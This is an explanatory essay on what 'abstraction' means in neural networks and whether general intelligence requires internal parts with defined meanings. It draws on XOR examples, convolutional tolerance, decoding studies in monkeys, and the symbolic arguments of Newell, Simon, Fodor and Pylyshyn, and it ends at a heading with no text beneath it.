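# Abstraction in neural networks: what the word can mean, and whether general intelligence needs internal parts with defined meanings

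## The parts of a neural network, and which of them are given a meaning

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the form of the steps, and a procedure called training sets the constants in them by repeatedly adjusting them to fit examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can have more than a hundred billion of these constants.

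People decide what a neural network's inputs stand for and how to read its outputs, but nobody decides what the numbers in between stand for. Much of the dispute over whether networks have "abstractions" (roughly, general notions such as "edge" or "plural" that cover many particular cases) starts from this difference. Some researchers think a machine needs internal parts with definite meanings to be generally intelligent. Others think a learned function spread over many parts is enough, and still others think training produces symbol-like structure that nobody designed.

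### Units, layers and training

The smallest working part is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a constant called a weight, adds up the products, adds another constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function to produce its activation. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) give a unit the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5. The total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87, and an S-shaped function called the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns it into 0.70. A more common choice today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The function has to be nonlinear because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so a stack of units without a nonlinear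 function could do no more than a single unit.

Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and any layers between them are hidden layers. In the standard arrangement, every unit takes in the activations of all the units in the previous layer. The activations of one layer, written as a list, form a vector.

Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one and computes the error as a single number. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and the program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this process, often millions of times. Developers keep some examples back as test data, to see whether the network does well on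 cases that were not used to set the weights. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) write in *Deep Feedforward Networks* that the designer only has to find the right general family of functions, not the precise function. The examples specify inputs and desired outputs but not what a middle layer should do, which is why the middle layers are called "hidden".

Most language models are transformers, which are more elaborate than ordinary layered networks. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Each position then has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer adds to rather than replaces. Components called attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds in a mixture of information from their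 vectors in those proportions. Small ordinary layered networks then process each position separately. At the end, the model converts the last position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe it in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the constants to make the actual token more probable in that context.

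### Where people put the meanings in

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures into cats and everything else. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784 numbers. If the list runs row by row, the thirtieth number stands for the brightness of the second pixel in the second row, because somebody wrote the program that way. If the programmer had scrambled the list the same way for every picture, a network with every unit connected to every input would have trained just as well. Token numbers also get their meaning by convention, from a table that pairs each number with a piece of text.

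The meaning of the network's outputs is also set by convention. A function called softmax turns the final scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become probabilities. The fifth is 0.74, and no other exceeds 0.10. The designer's list of labels determines whether 0.74 is the probability of a cat or of a teapot, and the right answers used in training came from the same list.

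In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever tell a story about a bank that turns down a customer, Lucie, because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank can explain what the score and entries in the network's input mean. The input is a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, including how many Twitter followers Lucie has and how many commercial posts she has liked. Lucie then points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its first number, 13,483, means. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself and that it gets information only from the network as a whole. It adds that the same program might have assessed political affiliation if it had been trained on different data.

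Nobody gave 13,483 a meaning, but the number might still vary with something about Lucie's finances, and the later layers might depend on it for that reason. The bank overlooks this possibility in its reply.

### Assigned, carried and used

A part of a neural network can have a meaning in three senses. People may have *assigned* it one. The part may *carry* information about the input, meaning that its value varies with some property of the input. Or later computation may *use* that information, meaning that the output depends on it.

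Carrying information is an easy standard to meet. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, observe that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. They add two conditions that information must meet before a system can use it. It has to matter to the system's goals, and it has to be in a format that later stages can read. The signals that leave the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but in a tangled form that the brain has to reprocess before a simple weighted sum could identify the object. Even information that is both relevant and easy to read may go unused, in which case a researcher can train a decoder to find it although nothing in the system depends on it. For language models, Baker and colleagues hold that showing use requires a different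 kind of evidence, namely that changing the internal state changes the output in a predictable way.

Correlation also doesn't settle *what* a part stands for. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise the disjunction problem, a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs produce a certain internal state, and so does a horse in poor light. The state then correlates better with "dog, or horse in poor light" than with "dog", and if it means the former, it is never wrong. Counting the response to the horse as a mistake requires some further fact that makes "dog" the content. Landau and Keren look for that fact in the state's function, which includes the job that learning or design has given it and what later parts of the system do with it.

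Philosophers have turned these ideas into tests, though they disagree about which conditions to include. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies three conditions to a small network that compares pairs of items. An inner variable represents "these two faces show the same expression" if it carries that information, if the network uses the information, and if the variable could misrepresent the faces. When the variable takes the value for "same" on two faces with different expressions, and the network then outputs the wrong label, the variable's error helps explain the wrong output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects to defining use relative to one task at a time, as Harding did in 2023, because claims about what a state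 represents then become less general. All of these accounts require that a state carry information and that the network use it, but none requires that a person assigned the meaning.

### Two networks for one task

A small task shows how little the assigned meanings determine about the rest of the network. Two inputs, x1 and x2, are each off (0) or on (1). The output should be 1 if exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, a function called XOR, for "exclusive or".

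No single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Minsky and Papert proved this in 1969. If the four possible inputs are plotted as the corners of a square, the two that should give 1 lie at opposite corners, and so do the two that should give 0, so both pairs have the same midpoint. The weighted sum at a midpoint is the average of the sums at the two ends. The sum at the shared midpoint would therefore have to be above the threshold, because both sums in the first pair are, and also not above it, because neither sum in the second pair is.

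A hidden layer of two ReLU units is enough. Network A, which Jurafsky and Martin use as their illustration, has

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2

Network B has

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- output = h1 + h2

| x1, x2 | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: output | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
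| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks have the same output column but different hidden columns. In A, h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 is active only when both are. The output subtracts h2 twice from h1, which cancels the count of 2 in the last row. In B, h1 is active when only the first input is on, h2 is active when only the second is on, and the output adds the two, so no unit in B counts the inputs.

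The hidden layers of A and B hold different information about the inputs. A's hidden layer has the values 1 and 0 whether only the first input is on or only the second, so nothing after that layer could recover which it was. B's hidden layer distinguishes those two cases, but it is 0 and 0 both when neither input is on and when both are. The only information about the inputs that the two layers have in common is whether exactly one input is on, which is also the output. The designer's conventions for x1, x2 and the output are the same in both networks, and they don't specify any meaning for h1 and h2.

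A and B agree only on the four on/off cases. When both inputs are 0.5, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. But the example doesn't depend on this difference, because another network matches B for every pair of inputs that are zero or more. Its hidden units are max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x1) and max(0, x2), and its output is twice the first minus the second plus the third. For these inputs, the second and third hidden units just copy x1 and x2.

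A hidden unit can also carry information that the network doesn't use. Suppose B has a third hidden unit, h3 = max(0, x1), whose connection to the output has a weight of zero. This unit records exactly whether the first input is on, and any decoder would find that information, but h3 has no effect on the output. Distinguishing such a unit from one the network uses requires an intervention: overwriting the unit's activation while the network runs and checking whether the output changes.

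Jurafsky and Martin wrote A's weights by hand, but in practice the weights would come from training. The meanings of h1 and h2 fit in one line each largely because the example is so small. In large networks, one unit often helps represent several unrelated features, which is called superposition.

### Whether the outputs mean what their labels say

So far, the outputs have seemed to be the parts whose meaning is least in doubt. Cappelen and Dever question that too, in reply to a sceptic who would rather avoid talk of meaning and simply treat a network's output as reliable evidence. Their example is a network that makes a light blink at photographs of stop signs. Its weights pick out some structural property of the pixels, S, which is probably too complicated for anyone to grasp. Training shows that most of the positive examples had S and most of the negative ones lacked it, but not that S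 and stop signs go together in general. Two networks trained on the same pictures, with some randomness in the process, classify new pictures slightly differently, so they must have learned to respond to different properties. The same problem arises with A and B, because the four on/off cases cannot show which of them training has produced.

Adversarial examples strengthen this worry. A few strips of coloured tape, or pixel changes too faint for a person to see, can reduce an image classifier's success rate from very high to very low. Cappelen and Dever note that calling the results misclassifications assumes the network was detecting stop signs. Without that assumption, the altered pictures just show what S was.

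A good test score rules out many candidates for S, because a property that coincided with stop signs only in the training pictures would fail to identify them in new ones. But the score rules out these candidates only for pictures like those in the test set, and the doctored pictures are different.

Cappelen and Dever argue that history and surroundings fix what an output means, much as they fix what a person's words refer to, and that no study of a network's internal computation will reveal it. By contrast, if content depends on what later parts do with a state, as Landau and Keren suggest, then tracing those parts is essential. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Cappelen and Dever are mostly concerned with outputs such as "high risk", whose meaning can come from the history of the labels that human assessors supplied. Nobody labelled the hidden units, so the way later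 layers use their values is a more promising guide to what they mean.

A more general doubt is whether any number in the system has a meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell his example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to other entries, so nothing connects the characters to the world. Programs that manipulate symbols by their shape appear to be in the same position, with the symbols having meaning only to the human reader. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that replacing symbols with vectors doesn't by itself help, since a language model trained on text relates vectors only to other vectors.

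Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless think the problem is soluble, and that some current models have partly solved it. They draw on theories in which an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, has acquired the function of doing so through selection or learning, and guides behaviour accordingly. Language models get this information indirectly, through text, much as most people can refer to enriched uranium because they have heard or read about it. It is harder to show that a model's states have the function of carrying this information, because training rewards predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the function can come from later training on human preferences, which can reward factual accuracy. In limited domains, it can also come from prediction itself, when a model predicts successfully because it tracks the world. On their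 view, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They do not claim that such models understand anything, and their conditions do not require that a person be able to say what a given hidden state refers to.

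## Six senses of "abstraction"

One researcher can report that a network has learned an abstraction while another denies it of the same network, and both can be right, because the word has at least six meanings in this debate. A single example helps to keep them apart. Take a network that receives an image of two shapes and answers "same" if they are identical apart from their location, which is how *MindSet* (2024), a set of tests for comparing networks with human vision, defines the task. The network could have an abstraction in any of these senses:

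1. Tolerance: the network ignores irrelevant detail, so that varied inputs get the same response. Two matching stars get the answer "same" wherever they are in the image.
2. Summary: some internal state is much smaller than the input but still answers a given set of questions. If the only question is whether the shapes match, one number is enough.
3. Role: a computation works the same way whatever fills its slots. The slots here are "first shape" and "second shape", and a single way of comparing them serves for stars, letters and teapots.
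4. Legible part: a person can say what some internal part, such as a unit, stands for, and can check it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires that the part carry the information and that the network use it, so removing a "same" unit would have to damage the network's ability to recognise matching pairs.
5. Algorithm: a procedure simpler than the network is true of it, which researchers call causal abstraction. "Encode each shape, then compare the codes" is true of the network if altering a code inside it alters the answer as the procedure predicts.
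6. Transfer: the network's behaviour carries a learned rule to new cases. After training on squiggles, it also gives the right answers for photographs. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) uses the word in roughly this way, defining abstraction as the extraction of general patterns and rules from particular instances.

An algorithm in this sense simplifies the network, whereas tolerance and summaries simplify the input.

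### Tolerance in convolutional networks

The idea that minds form general notions by leaving out detail is much older than neural networks. In 1690 John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle can't be of one particular kind, such as right-angled or equilateral, and must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this idea as self-contradictory. He and David Hume proposed instead that people reason about triangles in general by thinking of particular ones and letting them stand for the rest. But people still have to know which features of those triangles to ignore, and which triangles are typical enough to use. Hume attributed the choice of examples to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

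In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, show how abstraction can work without the magic. He calls what they do transformational abstraction. It solves the problem that a cat seen from the front can look more like a dog seen from the front than like the same cat seen from behind. Position, size and angle are "nuisance" variables, which change the image a great deal without changing what is in it.

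Every image can be treated as a point in a space, with similar-looking images close together. Images of cats occupy one region and images of dogs another, and at first the regions are tangled like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Each layer of the network moves the points, and by the last layer a flat boundary can separate the regions. The network only has to represent triangles as more like one another than like squares, and doesn't have to represent them all identically.

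The network does this by alternating two operations, filtering and pooling. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image, and its value is high wherever the image contains a particular pattern, such as a vertical edge. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each group of neighbouring filter values. For example, a row of five pixels might be 0 0 1 1 1, where 0 is dark and 1 is light, and a filter might subtract each pixel from the one to its right. The filter's values are then 0 1 0 0, and the 1 marks the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0 1 1 1 1 and the filter's values become 1 0 0 0. Pooling in pairs gives 1 0 in both cases, so later layers receive the same input. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 1 1, the filter gives 0 0 1 0, and pooling gives 0 1. One round of pooling therefore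 removes the effect of some shifts but not others. A second round, which takes the larger of the two remaining values, gives 1 for all three rows.

Pooling over filters for edges at different angles produces tolerance to rotation in the same way. Later filters respond to combinations of pooled edges, such as corners, and later pooling makes the network tolerant of shifts in their position. Training sets the filters' weights, so nobody has to define a cat by hand. The design came from neuroscience. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to it across a range of places. Fukushima built both kinds into a network in 1979. In principle a shallow network with enough units could approximate the same function, but Buckner cites a calculation that filters make edge detection alone roughly 60,000 times more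 efficient.

Buckner therefore defines abstraction as a matter of degree, relative to a range of classification tasks. One way of representing inputs is more abstract than another if it is more tolerant of the nuisance variation that makes those tasks difficult. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) relies on a similar idea when it credits the language model Qwen3.5-27B with shared abstractions. The model's activations were alike for grid puzzles that call for the same action, such as recolouring certain objects, even when the puzzles belonged to different concepts.

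Saying that such a network "ignores" detail is a little misleading. Buckner reports a 2016 finding that the deepest layers of an image network contain the most accessible information about nuisance variables such as an object's position, since an object's properties are easier to represent once the object has been picked out. So a network can separate cats from dogs and still keep track of where the cat is. Buckner uses this to answer Hume, arguing that if a network retains position and angle, it can run the transformations roughly in reverse and generate particular examples of a category, as some networks do when they draw chairs from new viewpoints. Pooling does discard some information, and these networks need additional assumptions or extra layers to fill it in.

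Buckner doubts that filtering and pooling alone could reach notions such as number or logical validity, which require a system to ignore every possible reordering of the things involved. Sameness is also hard to capture this way, because any shape can appear in a matching pair or a mismatched one, so no edge or corner identifies a match. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained a standard convolutional network from scratch on 6,400 images of random closed squiggles, half of them matching pairs. On new squiggles, neither this network nor a transformer did better than chance, so filtering and pooling can't be the whole explanation for the failure.

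### Summaries and the questions they answer

A network that answered "same" to every image would be perfectly tolerant but useless. It would not count as abstract in the summary sense, which depends on what information remains after the detail is removed.

Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, starts with the textbook example of a block sliding down a frictionless slope. A real block and slope contain trillions of atoms, but the textbook describes them with a few numbers, including the block's mass, position and velocity and the angle of the slope. These numbers are enough to calculate how fast the block will move, but not its temperature. Millidge concludes that an abstraction is good or bad only relative to the questions, or queries, that someone wants to answer with it.

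To make this exact, let x be the full state of the system and a a much shorter list of numbers that summarises it. Someone who knows only a should assume nothing further about x. Millidge captures this with the principle of maximum entropy: among all the probability distributions over x that fit a, choose the most spread-out one, written m(a). The "leak" for a query Q is then

L(Q) = D[ Q(p(x)) ‖ Q(m(a)) ]

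where p(x) is the true distribution and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer based on the summary is from the true answer. D is zero only when the two agree. The overall leak is the average over all the queries, weighted by the probability of each.

For example, suppose each shape shown to the same/different network is a square, a circle, a triangle or a star, which makes 16 ordered pairs, and the summary is just "same". Four pairs fit that summary, and the most spread-out guess gives each a probability of 1/4. The leak is zero for the query "do the shapes match?" For "is the first shape a circle?", the guess gives "yes" a probability of 1/4, so if both shapes are circles, the leak is log₂(4) = 2 bits. Someone who asks the two questions equally often then faces an average leak of 1 bit.

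A summary that has no leak for any query is called a sufficient statistic, but only a special family of distributions has sufficient statistics of a fixed size. At the other extreme, every summary is perfect for a query that always has the same answer. So the claim that a network has an abstraction in this sense is incomplete unless it specifies the queries. With only one query, the claim is very weak, because the output of any accurate classifier is a summary that answers the question the classifier was trained on. Millidge suspects that many systems have "natural" summaries that serve a wide range of queries, because large numbers of interacting random processes tend to preserve some kinds of information and lose others. Millidge presents this argument as speculative.

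The definition also allows the summary to have any format. A network could use a thousand units to encode the fact that two shapes match, scrambled so that no later layer could decode it, and the leak would still be zero.

### Decoders that work under new conditions

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test that does depend on format. It uses a linear decoder, which compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. For the same/different network, a researcher would train the decoder to read "same" or "different" from a hidden layer using only red shapes, then test it on blue ones. The variable is in an abstract format if the decoder does better on the new condition than it would if the activation patterns for the different conditions were positioned at random. The paper calls the decoder's score on the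 new condition cross-condition generalisation performance.

Ordinary decoding is a much easier test. Suppose the four combinations of same or different with red or blue produce four unrelated patterns across many units. A decoder trained on all four can separate any two from the other two, so it can tell whether the shapes match, but if it is trained only on the red pairs, it will do no better than chance on the blue ones.

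Bernardi and colleagues tried the test on monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, a correct response earned a drink. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and rewards for all four images changed without warning. After seeing some of the images under the new rules, the monkeys did better than chance on the images they hadn't yet seen under those rules, which suggests that they tracked which set of rules, or "context", was in force.

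The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Around the start of a trial, before the neurons responded to the new image, ordinary decoders could read most of the 35 divisions, but very few were in an abstract format. Context was in an abstract format in all three areas. The monkey's previous action was decodable in all three but abstract only in the prefrontal areas. Shortly after the image appeared, a decoder could read the context from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but the cross-condition score there was at chance. On trials where the monkeys made errors, the cross-condition score for context fell in all three areas, but ordinary decoding didn't fall significantly. This is a correlation, but it suggests the format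 has something to do with performance.

The same team trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. In the second hidden layer, those two ways of splitting the digits into equal groups were in an abstract format and the other 33 were not, yet a decoder could read all 35 almost perfectly. Bernardi and colleagues note that a network therefore doesn't need an abstract format to report any of them.

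Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, express the idea as an angle. Take the average activations for red squares and subtract those for red circles, which gives a vector u_red. Do the same for blue shapes to get u_blue. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between them:

α = (u_red · u_blue) / (|u_red| |u_blue|)

If the two vectors are parallel, α is 1, and "square rather than circle" is the same direction for both colours. Under mild assumptions, a decoder trained on red shapes misclassifies blue ones at a rate of about Φ(−kα). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and k is half the length of u_blue divided by the spread of the blue activations along the decoder's direction. With k = 2, the error rate is about 2% when α is 1, 16% when α is 0.5 and 50% when α is 0. In a convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on pictures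 of three-dimensional shapes, α did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1.

Brains can learn the format too. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compared neurons' preferences for one context over another under two pairs of colours. At first, preferences under one pair were not significantly correlated with preferences under the other. After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set of stimuli worked on the other.

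### Sameness in trained networks

Tartaglini and colleagues got much better results when they started with a vision transformer that had already learned to match images with captions, a form of training called CLIP, than when they started from scratch. After further training on squiggles, the pretrained network scored 97.7% on handwritten characters, 99.1% on coloured and textured shapes and 96.7% on photographs of objects. These are medians of five runs, one of which did substantially worse. Earlier networks had transferred less well. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) describes work by Puebla and Bowers in which convolutional networks handled new shapes that looked like the training shapes, but often failed on pairs of lines or arrows.

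A network trained on photographs instead of squiggles scored 99.8% on coloured shapes but 50.0%, which is chance, on squiggles. Tartaglini and colleagues found that vision transformers tend to compare colour or texture when they can, and learn to compare shape only when the training images have neither. The network may well have applied a rule to new cases, but a different rule from the one the researchers had in mind. Anyone who claims that a network has transferred a rule therefore has to specify which rule.

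*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that take in both images and text apply a new name to a pattern or to the shapes that form it. The models saw two pictures with the same nonsense name, for instance two rows of shapes that each run small, large, small. They then chose whether the name also applied to a picture with the same pattern in new shapes or to one that reused the old shapes but broke the pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pattern every time. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32% of the time, and 83% when told to think step by step.

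Scores of this kind don't show how a network makes the comparison. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked inside vision transformers of the kind that had scored well. Early layers mostly processed each object separately, and later layers compared them. When the team transferred colour information from one image to another, the network's answer could change from "different" to "same". They then inserted colour or shape vectors that no image had produced. The comparison still worked well for sums of existing vectors and less well for blends of them, but it failed for random vectors. The network therefore had a role mechanism that accepted some new fillers but not others.

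*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a harder version of the task, in which a network has to determine whether two pairs are both matched or both mismatched. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers could not map this algorithm onto the network when they treated groups of hidden units as the algorithm's variables. They could after rotating the layer's activations, which means that each pair's result corresponded to a fixed mixture of many units.

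### Abstraction without legible parts

A rotation also shows why most senses of the word don't require legible parts. Suppose a designer builds a network that describes each shape, wherever it is, by its number of corners and number of holes. A plain square is (4, 0) and a square with two holes is (4, 2). The network subtracts one description from the other, squares the differences and adds them up, and answers "same" if the total is zero. For these two squares the total is 0 + 4 = 4, so the network answers "different".

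If the designer now rotates every description by 45 degrees, the plain square becomes (2.83, 2.83) and the one with holes becomes (1.41, 4.24). Each number differs by 1.41 between the two shapes, so the squared differences add up to 2 + 2 = 4, as before. A rotation never changes the distance between two points, so the network gives the same answer as the original for every pair of shapes, including pairs the designer never thought of. It still tolerates changes of position, summarises thousands of pixels in two numbers, compares all shapes in one way, and transfers to new shapes as well as before. But the first unit no longer counts corners or holes. Its value is 2.12 for both a plain triangle and a square with one hole. With a hundred properties instead of two, a rotation could make every unit a mixture of all hundred.

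Anyone who knows the rotation can undo it, so corners and holes are still there as mixtures of units, and some researchers would count such a mixture as a legible part. But a trained network may not have started from nameable properties, and then there might be no rotation that recovers them. The monkeys' neurons were more like the rotated network than the original. Few responded to just one variable, and Bernardi and colleagues found that the abstract format didn't depend mainly on those few. They also point out that rotating the activity patterns leaves the cross-condition score unchanged.

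Legibility doesn't guarantee the other senses either. A network that can't tell matching shapes from mismatched ones may still have a unit that records the brightness of one pixel, which is easy to state and check. A true algorithm guarantees little more, because it may be the wrong one for the task, such as "compare the average brightness of the two shapes". Transfer doesn't guarantee a role mechanism, since a network that compares colours could give the same answers on any limited set of tests as one that compares whole shapes. The table applies these points to the same/different network, counting only single units or groups of units as parts.

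| If the network has | it must also have | Does this require a legible part? |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | none of the others | No |
| Summary | tolerance of the details that the summary leaves out | No |
| Role | an algorithm ("fill the slots, then compare"); also transfer, if earlier layers encode the new shapes properly | No |
| Legible part | none of the others | Yes, by definition |
| Algorithm | none of the others | No, but a person must be able to state the algorithm's variables, which may match mixtures of units |
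| Transfer | tolerance of the differences between old and new cases; a summary for one query, because the output answers it | No |

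## The case that intelligence needs parts with defined meanings

On the classical view in cognitive science, thinking consists of operations on symbols, and nothing without symbols can be generally intelligent. The view's main defenders want parts that keep the same role or meaning wherever the system uses them, and mostly don't care whether a person could read them.

### Symbols that a system can use

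Newell and Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, gave the view its boldest form in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They proposed a law about intelligence and compared it to the germ theory of disease, a short, qualitative claim that researchers can use to decide what to look for.

Newell and Simon used "symbol" to mean a physical pattern that can form part of a larger pattern, which they called an expression. A physical symbol system is a machine that creates, changes, copies and destroys expressions. An expression *designates* an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. For example, a memory address designates a location in a computer's memory, because a program that has the address can read or change what is stored there. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates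 a process and the system can carry out that process. Newell and Simon also required that any symbol can designate any expression, that the system can modify expressions in arbitrary ways, that expressions last until something changes them, and that there is essentially no limit on how many the system can hold.

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence, and "necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. By general intelligence they mean the scope of intelligence seen in human action, where a system can behave in any real situation in ways that suit its ends and adapt to the circumstances, within some limits of speed and complexity.

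Newell and Simon presented this as a generalisation from evidence, not a theorem. For sufficiency, they cited twenty years of programs that played chess, solved puzzles and handled some natural language. They had less evidence for necessity. Some of it came from psychologists, who had written symbolic programs that modelled how people solve problems, taking some of the mechanisms from transcripts of people thinking aloud. There was also no rival theory specific enough to test by building a system, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

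The lack of a rival was a reasonable argument in 1976, but it is much weaker now that trained networks can do so much. A defender of the hypothesis can still predict that analysis will show these networks to be symbol systems. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute by building a successful machine, because the machine might be a symbol system that nobody has analysed yet.

Under this definition, an expression designates an object because of what the system can do with it. The definition doesn't mention a human reader, and Newell and Simon note that they don't restrict the term "symbol" to the symbols people use. The words "on analysis" imply that an investigator could eventually find the symbols, but not that anybody assigned them.

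### The argument from systematic thought

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used the classical view to attack connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Both sides agreed that minds contain representations but disagreed about whether those representations have parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds one of the form "P and Q", it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains the expression "A" as a part. In the connectionist machine, a node labelled "A and B" excites another node labelled "A". This gives the same result, but no part of the first node means A. The "A" appears only in the node's label, which is there for the reader. Swapping the labels would not change how the machine runs, whereas changing the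 symbols on the tape would change what the classical machine does.

Their main argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.
3. The parts must mean roughly the same thing in both arrangements. Otherwise, being able to think one thought would be no help with the other.
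4. A network whose nodes are related only by causing one another's activity has no such parts, so nothing about its design leads anyone to expect systematic thought.
5. A network can be wired up to have such parts, but then it merely implements a symbol system, and the symbol system does the explaining.

The first premise is that certain abilities come together. A native English speaker who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat can also say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, while someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say only the first. Likewise, anyone who can infer that John went to the shop from sentences naming him among two or four people who went there can also infer it from a sentence naming him among three. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to animals, though they admit this is a bet. They think an animal that could learn to pick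 the picture with the square above the triangle could also learn to pick the one with the triangle above the square. They chose this premise partly because connectionists could hardly deny it, whereas connectionists did deny the starting claim of an older argument, that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences.

The third premise allows for exceptions. "Kick the bucket" doesn't get its meaning from "kick" and "bucket", so knowing the idiom is little help with other sentences. But if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, and this follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

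Connectionists most wanted to resist the fourth premise. One proposal was to represent a thought as a set of features, such as {John-as-subject, loves, Mary-as-object}. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this fails for sentences with two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" gives the same set of features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", would separate the two, but with 1,000 names and 100 verbs, the simplest sentences alone would need 100 million of them. Spreading each representation over many units doesn't solve the problem either, because the pieces of a pattern need not mean anything themselves.

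A connectionist could also decide to build only networks that have a node for "the girl loves John" whenever they have one for "John loves the girl". The fifth premise is that this policy would make networks compatible with systematic thought without explaining it. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that some mechanism would still have to enforce the policy in nature, and the only one they knew of was a symbol system. *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the dispute, describes connectionism as either failing to explain systematic thought or explaining it by implementing a "language of thought", in which case it is no alternative to one.

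The argument requires representations made of parts with stable meanings, and processes that respond to how those parts are arranged. It doesn't require one unit per symbol, and Fodor and Pylyshyn say that the choice between localist and distributed codes makes little difference to their case. The system also doesn't have to store its rules explicitly, and nobody outside it has to be able to read the parts.

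The argument does require the parts to be physically present in some sense, and the first replies addressed this requirement. Paul Smolensky proposed codes in which the parts can be recovered from the vector for the whole without being separate pieces of it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

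The weakest part of the argument is the word "merely" in the fifth premise. If a network learned to implement a symbol system, Fodor and Pylyshyn would be right about how thinking works, but nobody would have had to design the symbols. That would be very welcome to anyone trying to build an intelligent machine. They also assume that only a classical design could make a network systematic, but training might do so too if the examples rewarded systematic behavior.

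### Variables, and the infants who listened to syllables

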